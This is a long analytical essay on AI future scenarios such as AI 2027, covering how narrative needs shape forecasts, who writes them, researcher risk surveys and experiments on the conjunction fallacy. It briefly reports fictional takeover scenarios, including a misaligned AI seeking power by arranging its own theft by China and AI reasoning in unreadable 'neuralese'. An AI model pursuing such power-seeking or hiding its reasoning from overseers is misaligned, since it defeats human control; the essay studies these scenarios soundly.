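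Researchers at Cambridge have studied such differences through the Global AI Narratives project, which led to *Imagining AI* (2023), an essay collection edited by Cave and Dihal. In one chapter, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions place people within nature rather than above it, which may make a superior intelligence seem less threatening. In another, Abeba Birhane describes the spread of Western technology companies in Africa as a form of colonisation. The essays interpret ideas rather than count texts, so they can't establish how common either view is. They do suggest that a Chinese or African scenario might begin from a different fear than *AI 2027* does, rather than just moving its plot to Shanghai or Nairobi.

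## How the needs of storytelling change a forecast

Scenario writers have to turn many possible futures into one sequence of events that readers can follow. Some of the changes they make, such as inventing a company name, are harmless, but others alter the forecast, for example by moving events earlier or giving a close contest a single leader.

In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (jasmi.news), Kokotajlo recalls an early workshop where everyone had to write a story about the future they expected. Some, including him, wrote a timeline of dated events, while many others invented a character and described a day in her life. A story like that can show what ordinary life in the future feels like, but it doesn't explain how the world got there, as a timeline does.

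Kokotajlo thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality. He says his team didn't choose the events of *AI 2027* to entertain, but Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Anyone with the drafts could check whether Alexander's rewriting changed only the style.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

The team started from the present, asked "what would happen next", and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then threw the story away and started over many times. When they got to the wildest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games and took ideas from the results. They ran about 25 in all, and more than 100 people commented on drafts.

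The AI Futures Project says in *AI 2027* that it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In a footnote, the group admits that the hopeful ending was harder to write because this time it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

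In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland says his team tried for a while to write a happy ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but every version needed geopolitical assumptions they found unrealistic. They kept a hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

The team behind *AI 2027* wrote one ending by following events forward, but for the other they chose the outcome first and then looked for events that could lead to it. Giving readers a choice between the two makes them look equally plausible. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms considers only the race ending realistic and thinks the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.

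This history, which comes from the team itself, is evidence against the suspicion that they chose extinction first and worked backwards. Writers can also favour an outcome without intending to. When the host asked how the team had decided that the AI would end up with the wrong goals, Lifland said this was probably just their median view from the start, and that such views are hard to change.

### Fewer companies and bigger steps

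*AI 2027* has one leading American company, OpenBrain, with its rivals three to nine months behind. AXRP's host asked whether the scenario had a single leader because that was easier for readers to follow. Lifland instead said that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he wrote the first draft in early 2024, and the team assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they were preparing to publish, but they kept the single leader because changing the number would have affected the whole story.

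Harms objects strongly to the idea of a single leading company. Researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish their results, so he expects the main American companies to stay nearly level. Lifland agrees that this would change the plot. Companies under pressure from close rivals would probably release their systems sooner, and the public would know more about the latest AI. Several centres of power could restrain each other, though the companies might also take more risks. The AI Futures Project later published a scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind.

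Lifland's account shows that a detailed plot can preserve an assumption after its authors have begun to doubt it. The outdated assumption could make the story too dull as easily as too dramatic.

Writers also raise the stakes as a story goes on. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, each more capable than the last. AI 2027 discloses in a footnote that the company would really release new models more often, but that the scenario leaves out the smaller releases for brevity. This is a small distortion that makes steady progress look like a few large jumps.

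The preference for conflict is harder to demonstrate. Kokotajlo's team held a contest for alternative scenarios and got about 15 entries, most of them poor. He marked one down because a speech by the Pope led the whole world to cooperate, and he also marked down one in which life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out. Both judgements are reasonable, but together they favour stories in which trouble builds up visibly. But his standards don't require a showdown, since he praised Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*, which has no decisive moment.

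### Stories have to end

Unlike a forecast, which can stop at any date, a story seems unfinished if it stops with nothing settled. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* ended that way, with a promise of a sequel about 2027 and beyond. Alexander presents the new scenario as that sequel in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten.

AI 2027's race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, is more definite than its authors' beliefs. Eli Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) killing all humans at less than 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Such an AI might spare people because keeping them alive would take few of its resources and it might care about them slightly. An ending in which people lose power but survive would have fitted the authors' beliefs about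 equally well.

Belief and text clearly differ, but the reason is uncertain. Lifland never says that the team chose extinction because it made a better ending. They may just have needed to pick some ending, as they had to pick some goals for the AI. He recalls giving the goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since any specific guess was unlikely to be right.

### Delays and shocks

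Lifland also describes a problem with choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for the month will never include such an event, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, but critics can mock any particular surprise as far-fetched.

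Harms makes the same point when he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". His examples of missing shocks include a war over Taiwan, high tariffs on AI chips and an important chief executive being exposed as a criminal. Adding a few such shocks would make the story's general strangeness more realistic but its details less so, because those particular events probably won't happen.

He compares the result to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects will take. In an invented example, a project has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three, independently of the others. A writer who picks the likelier result for each stage will have the project finish in five years. That is the most probable of the 32 possible sequences, but its probability is only 8%, and the median finishing time is nine years.

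In this example, surprises can only cause delays. Real surprises can also speed AI up. If they did so as often and by as much, leaving surprises out would make a story too uneventful, but it wouldn't make its dates too early. Harms argues that the longest delays would be larger than the largest speedups, since a hardware breakthrough might save some time but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay AI by far more. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure the difference.

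Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar compromise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they ask readers to imagine describing modern life to someone in 1925. Most people then had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, so an accurate account of social media or obesity would have needed a lot of explanation and sounded absurd. For the same reason, they call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

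### Why the likeliest date comes early

A writer who allows fully for delays can still end up with an early date by setting the story in the single most likely year. AI can't arrive in the past, but it could take decades longer than expected, so forecasts of its arrival usually have a long tail of late dates. In such a forecast, the most likely year (the mode) comes before the median, the year with half the probability on each side.

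A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If the median wait is 6 years and σ, which measures the spread, is 0.8, then

mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 6 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 3.2 years

| | Years from now | Chance that AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.2 | 21% |
| Median | 6.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.3 | 66% |

A writer who uses the forecast's mode, its most likely date, will set the arrival of AI a little over three years away, although the forecast gives a 79% chance that it will take longer. The chance that it will arrive within six months of that date is only about 11%, but no other one-year period is noticeably more likely.

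Real forecasts had a similar shape when *AI 2027* came out. Harms points to prediction sites where forecasts for human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031. He correctly expected people to fault the scenario for being too fast, and wished its warning to readers had been more prominent.

The team's median forecasts were later than 2027. In replies to readers on its blog, the AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. In November 2025, the team added a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published. Alexander had already suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team expected events to move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

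But they originally chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median, which moved to 2028 while they were writing. Alexander says they kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and because "it would be annoying to change". As with OpenBrain's lead, reluctance to rewrite helped preserve an older view. If Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2026 instead, the same reluctance would have made the story's date too late.

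The MIRI book is a clearer case of storytelling making a date earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares were uncertain about the real date and chose a near start because it was easier to write. Distant settings are harder to write about, so this pressure always favours an early start.

### Does the writing make the forecast convincing?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 looks like science but relies mostly on narrative technique. He identified some of the techniques with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison. At the point where readers might ask how engineers built Agent-3, for example, the story moves to the White House, where the president has seen an early version in a briefing. The language also starts out fairly neutral and becomes more emotional later, when it describes AI systems in human terms.

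Marcus's more substantial complaint is that the story never properly explains how each system improves on the last. *AI 2027* does name methods, such as training on data that AI generates and "neuralese", a way for AI to reason without words. Marcus dismisses neuralese as science fiction jargon and doubts that training on AI-generated data works outside fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Harms calls the description of Agent-2's training "excellent", but he agrees that neuralese would need an algorithmic breakthrough and considers it a major uncertainty. Harms expects AI to cause a catastrophe and Marcus doesn't, so their agreement that this step is uncertain deserves some weight.

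Marcus also tries to show how improbable the story is by imagining eight necessary developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplying the probabilities to get about 4 in 100 billion. He says he treats the developments as independent for simplicity, but an AI that speeds up research would make later advances more likely. If the first development had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the probability of all eight would be about 1%.

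Kokotajlo accepts that the probability of the exact story in *AI 2027* is extremely small. He and Marcus disagree about how many other stories would end in a similar place, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story can't settle that. Marcus is right that vivid detail can make an unlikely story feel likely, a mistake related to the conjunction fallacy. But he doesn't test whether the techniques he lists had that effect on readers of *AI 2027*.

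*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* offers a quick test for forecasts that storytelling may have shaped too much. It recommends being more suspicious of a prediction that would make a good plot, describes interesting times and is supposed to come true within three or four decades. *AI 2027* meets all three conditions. An accurate forecast of the Second World War made in 1938 would also have met them, so a forecast that meets them can still be right.

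### What concrete detail exposes

People usually defend detailed stories by saying that writing down what happens next exposes gaps that an abstract argument can hide. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes one such gap, which the team found while working on the scenario that became *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI reached the level of a superhuman programmer, but realised that neither country could reliably check the other's compliance because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop it, and also changed their real-world policy priorities.

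The essay applies the same method to other people's proposals. Someone who wants America to win the race to human-level AI has to say what America would do with a one-year lead over China. Someone who wants to retrain office workers has to say which jobs they would move to, and how long those jobs would last if AI researchers were also improving robots.

War games can expose gaps that the writers would have missed on their own. Kokotajlo told Sun about a game in which players asked their advanced AI systems to build reliable lie detectors, a technology the team hadn't thought about before. Leaders could then prove every day that they were obeying a treaty, so agreements became much easier to reach. The president also used the detectors to test his officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

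These examples show that writing and playing through a story can change its authors' minds. Finding out whether it also makes their forecasts more accurate would require comparing forecasts made with and without the exercise.

The team also acknowledges that detail has drawbacks. It is hard to write in a story that something happens "with 38% probability", so likely and unlikely events look equally certain. Writing out one path may also make writers overconfident about it, because people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them. The team responds by writing several scenarios with different starting points and preferring policies that would work in most of them. Lifland told AXRP that one author's new scenario with close rivals already differed from *AI 2027* in how a misaligned AI tries to gain power, with the AI arranging for China to steal it.

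## Who writes AI scenarios and what they believe about risk

Several people who wrote the best-known AI scenarios work for small nonprofits concerned with the dangers of AI. As a group, they seem more worried than most researchers in the field. Their scenarios often end in ways that match their worries. Their beliefs may explain those endings, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

### The authors and their forecasts

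The *AI 2027* website has short biographies of its five authors. Kokotajlo used to do research at OpenAI. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean was still a student at Harvard. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Alexander is a blogger. In his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also introduces a venture investor on the team, whose firm invested early in Anthropic.

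The AI Futures Project and MIRI depend on grants and donations, presumably from people who already take AI risk seriously. Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI when he published *Situational Awareness*, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor work at Princeton University, and *Gradual Disempowerment* has several authors who work in Europe or Canada.

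| Author | Stated chance of catastrophe | Stated arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity (June 2024) | Automated coder by mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Under 50% that a misaligned AI would kill everyone (August 2026) | Automated coder by mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certain if companies build superintelligence with present methods (2025) | Uncertain |
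| Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover (April 2023) | Takeover possible within 6–12 months (November 2026) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decline to give one (2024) | Decades for AI to spread through the economy (2025) |

These figures measure different things. Kokotajlo's 70%, which he gave to the *New York Times*, includes disasters that fall short of extinction. Christiano's 22% covers only AI takeover. In the same blog post, he gave a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly spoil its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky also refuses to give a percentage, but he asserts that everyone will die if companies go ahead.

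The arrival dates in the table are medians for a fairly modest milestone, the automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say that an AI company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

These dates also change considerably. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026, the group had moved towards earlier dates again, with Kokotajlo's median coming forward from late 2029 and Lifland's from early 2032. Both had concluded that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the ability an automated coder would need, after being impressed by a new AI model.

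In August, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November; according to its title, the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with moving timelines earlier but puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 below 50%.

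A published scenario stays the same when its author's views change. Christiano wrote *What failure looks like*, the best-known slow-catastrophe scenario, in 2019, when his median outcome was that people avoid catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November, according to Mowshowitz, he was calling for a pause.

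### What wider groups expect

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, after surveys of 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The project collected the new answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

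*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the main risk question, which is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the project combined three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

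The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
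| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Someone who expects the future in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people survive without influence, could give AI Impacts a high probability and the tournament a very low one. The institute's more recent expert panel answered a question about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, so its results won't match AI Impacts' either.

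Predicted arrival dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the date by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, down from 2061 in the 2016 survey. Respondents gave 2098 when the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable. AI Impacts says it can't fully explain the 56-year gap between two questions that sound almost the same.

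In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave the panel's median for artificial general intelligence as 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The definition required AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's mid-2028, because a company could automate its programming long before AI met that standard.

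Readers have often misread another of the panel's numbers. The organisers asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Wladawsky-Berger nevertheless presents the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute corrected its own wording after criticism, and titotal, who also wrote *Slopworld 2035*, played an important part in the correction.

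Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of its questions take the point of view of people who already fear extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the method because they misunderstand it. A University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns gives Dietterich's worry some support. It is described in *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an article on the anonymous website Intelligibberish. However, a researcher could leave extinction off a list of concerns and still think it 5% likely.

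The AI Impacts sample could also understate researchers' concern about AI risk. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the project used to build its list.

Despite these doubts, the typical researcher expects humanity to avoid catastrophe. The median respondent gives about a one in ten chance of extinction, takeover or a lasting loss of human influence, while six of the 13 endings compared earlier involve such outcomes. Those texts were not a random sample, but the gap is wide enough to need an explanation.

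Many researchers are also both hopeful and afraid, which a scenario with a single ending can't show. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

### Why worried authors might write catastrophes

People who think AI may kill everyone have a good reason to spend months writing about it. If the 26% of researchers who gave a risk of at least 25% were five times as likely as the rest to write a scenario, they would make up about 64% of scenario authors. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but a similar effect appears in a set of video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, made by the nonprofit Palisade Research. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about half, and another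 at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers admit that they used their own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. Kokotajlo is one of the interviewees, so the series partly features the same people who write the scenarios.

Authors may also choose an ending because it makes a useful warning or goal. The strongest evidence comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave *AI 2027* one ending in which everyone dies and then made *AI 2040* end well. Its purpose had changed, as it wrote *AI 2040* as a recommendation. The group can't have become less worried in between, since its forecasts moved towards earlier dates in the months before it published the second scenario. titotal similarly considers his own nuclear war story very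 unlikely. An author's beliefs are therefore a poor guide to the ending unless one also knows the author's purpose.

Funders and employers might determine who writes AI scenarios. A donor who fears AI will probably support writers who fear it too, and a researcher who expects slow, ordinary change may find nobody willing to pay for a year's work on a scenario about it. Career histories fit this explanation, but they fit the other explanations equally well, since worried people also seek out worried employers. A funder's list of rejected proposals would help distinguish selection by funders from self-selection, because it would show whether authors with milder expectations had applied.

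Finally, learning about AI risk could make people both more worried and more likely to write about it. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that the least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. If studying these ideas reveals a real danger, the authors' fears reflect expertise. But people who are already afraid have more reason to read about the danger, and Field's survey doesn't show which came first. The tournament is evidence against this explanation, because superforecasters debated the AI experts for months and remained much less worried.

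Readers can infer little about the risk from the number of frightening scenarios if funders pick the authors, but quite a lot if knowledge of AI leads people both to worry and to write.

### Optimistic essays by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have large audiences and commercial reasons to sound hopeful. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do for health, poverty, government and work if everything goes right. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also said he had seldom written about the benefits before, partly because such talk from an AI company can look like propaganda.

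In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, which is higher than most AI researchers estimate. Someone who had read only the essay would be unlikely to guess this. The essay states the condition it assumes, but readers who pass it on can easily leave that out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and expected robots that could do useful work in the physical world to arrive around 2027. But he also described people adapting step by step, still loving their families and swimming in lakes. The essay comes close to describing a fast takeoff with no decisive moment, which none of the texts compared earlier does. In 2015, Altman had said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *AI 2027* starts from his more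 recent promise of a "glorious future" and explores what that might look like.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press. His post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check. However, Amodei gave his 25% figure publicly, and in September 2026 he openly called for slower development, and Altman agreed. The leaders' cheerful essays therefore give only a partial picture of both their public statements and their beliefs.

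Wladawsky-Berger reports that the industry leaders, who are more hopeful, also expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the expert panel does. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. Redwood works on the danger of AI systems that resist control, so in this case the safety researcher expected powerful AI later than the developer did. The superforecasters were the least worried group in the tournament, but in 2026 they too gave an early date. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts' median.

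Worried authors and hopeful executives imagine different endings, but both mostly write about rapid, enormous change. Neither group has much reason to describe a future in which AI matters about as much as email.

### The stories that scholars miss

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 and asked them which stories about AI were common and which were absent. The scholars came from computing, engineering, literature, media and the social sciences, and 16 of them did not identify as male.

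The scholars complained that stories about AI were either threatening or far too optimistic. They mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other science fiction. They blamed novelists, the media and large technology companies, which they thought exaggerated to attract attention or sell products.

Participants mostly felt that stories about small, useful applications of AI were missing. One scholar pointed out that AI does much of its good work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where storytellers and the public rarely go. The paper prints this remark twice and credits it to two different participants. Others wanted stories about AI that helps people write music, cares for the elderly or waters the lawn. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," one participant said. Over half talked about art and creativity.

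These interviews support the idea that everyday futures seldom reach the public, but they are weak evidence of how many exist. Chubb and colleagues say they studied experts' impressions of the stories, not the stories themselves. They also asked about "dominant narratives" from the start, and they concede that this partly explains why all the interviewees treated those narratives as known and polarised. Barnett's review showed that computing researchers write many small futures that outsiders never see, so a scholar could easily conclude that a story doesn't exist when it is only obscure.

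The experts had their own slant. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the idea that AI could replace people as "absolute nonsense". They said this more than two years before ChatGPT, and fewer scholars would say it so confidently now. The stories they listed as missing also tended to be about benefits they hoped to see. Stories of slow decline, like *Slopworld 2035*, are just as absent from most bookshops, but people are unlikely to mention them when asked what they want from AI.

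### How to test whether beliefs cause endings

A proper test would need to record what people believe about risk before they write scenarios. A researcher could survey everyone on a list like AI Impacts' and follow them for several years to see who publishes a scenario, who funds it and how it ends. This would show how much more likely worried people are to write, and whether funding makes a further difference.

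An experiment could separate the motives more cleanly. Researchers chosen at random would each write a scenario. Half would describe the future they thought most likely, and half the future they most wanted politicians to consider. Because everyone would have to write, differences in the urge to publish could not affect the result, and any average difference between the two halves would come from the scenario's purpose. To test the effect of belief, the experimenters could first give some writers a strong argument that AI is dangerous and see whether their endings were darker than the others'.

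Nobody appears to have done either study. The early workshop that Kokotajlo described had part of the design, because everyone present had to write a story, but the participants had chosen to come. The organisers of the contest for alternatives to *AI 2027* could also easily have asked entrants for their probabilities before they started writing.

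## Experiments and interviews on how stories affect readers

Every detail that an author adds to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. People often judge the pair to be more likely anyway, especially when one event seems to explain the other. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

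The table below gives invented probabilities for four events like those in *AI 2027*.

| Event | Probability, given the events above it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates its own coding by a stated year | 50% | 50% |
| A rival country steals the system | 60% | 30% |
| An employee leaks a warning to the press | 50% | 15% |
| A committee votes to carry on | 60% | 9% |

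A reader who accepts each step may come away thinking the story will probably happen, but its chance is only 9%. Other stories may lead to the same ending, as with the eight developments whose probabilities Marcus multiplied.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and published the results in 1983. Most participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended that year.

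| Outcome | Average estimate alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (invasion of Poland) |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |

These averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers. The forecasters gave the longer diplomatic story more than three times the probability of the shorter one.

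Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the added detail corrected an oversight. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* who had never considered how a company could lose control of its AI might have good reason to worry more afterwards.

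But people make the mistake even when the extra detail adds no information. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose it.

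Asking for a count instead of a percentage can reduce the error considerably. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did.

Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* applies these findings to futurists, who might write "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" that readers accept whole.

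### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

Even without a detailed story, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others that Jimmy Carter had. In his 1978 paper, he reported that each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. He found a similar effect when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

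Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining could also change behaviour. They visited homeowners in Arizona, told some about the benefits of cable television, and asked others to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined using it subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard the information. The effect was large, but subscribing to cable television is a much smaller decision than changing one's mind about the future of humanity.

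Later experiments found limits to this effect. Ariel Levi and John Pryor (1987) asked people to predict the winner of a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Merely imagining one man's victory did not change their predictions, but thinking about reasons for it did. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle pain, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

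If these results carry over to AI scenarios, the step-by-step explanation in *AI 2027* should be more persuasive than a single frightening image of its ending. People who try to picture an ordinary future and find it difficult might also come to doubt it for that reason alone.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for this difficulty in interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom was taking a science or engineering degree. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and 30 in 2024–25. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected.

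When describing negative futures, students talked about wars against robots or machine dictatorships, and about a third used a film title as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of positive futures were short and vague. Many hoped for better healthcare or an easier life in which robots washed the dishes, and the interviews contained only a few references to hopeful science fiction. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

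Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

However, the students rarely treated films as predictions. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, six considered it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. They typically placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away and considered them unlikely. They thought the modest good futures, with helpful household robots, were more achievable. The futures that were easiest to imagine were therefore not the ones the students most expected, which makes it harder to apply Carroll's result directly to AI.

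A few students became more hopeful because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. In the second set of interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. Their concerns shifted towards misinformation and jobs, although some thought the new tools made the films look more realistic.

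The interviews can't show that films cause the gap. Harm may be easier to describe than a good society, which has to suit people who want different things. The students were also young, educated and from one city. Vicsek and Pinter suggest using backcasting, in which people choose a desirable future and work backwards from it, to produce more detailed hopeful stories.

In *Instant Futures*, Kloetzer and Kloetzer (2025) found a similar gap in writing. Over four years, 88 students at a Swiss university chose a place they knew well and spent ten minutes writing about it 30 years into a future they wouldn't want. They shared these texts, then spent another ten minutes writing about a future they would want. The researchers searched all 176 texts for ideas borrowed from fiction.

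| | Undesirable futures | Desirable futures |
|---|---|---|
| No visible fictional or cultural source | 23% | 36% |
| Most common theme | Polluted, lifeless world (31%) | Everyday ecology, such as organic farming (31%) |

More than half of the desirable futures resembled the past, often the writer's childhood. The share describing a world that had solved its problems, without explaining how, rose from 5% in the first year to 38% in the fourth. The numbers are small, with only 19 students in the first year, but the missing explanations matter more if Levi and Pryor were right that reasons are what persuade people.

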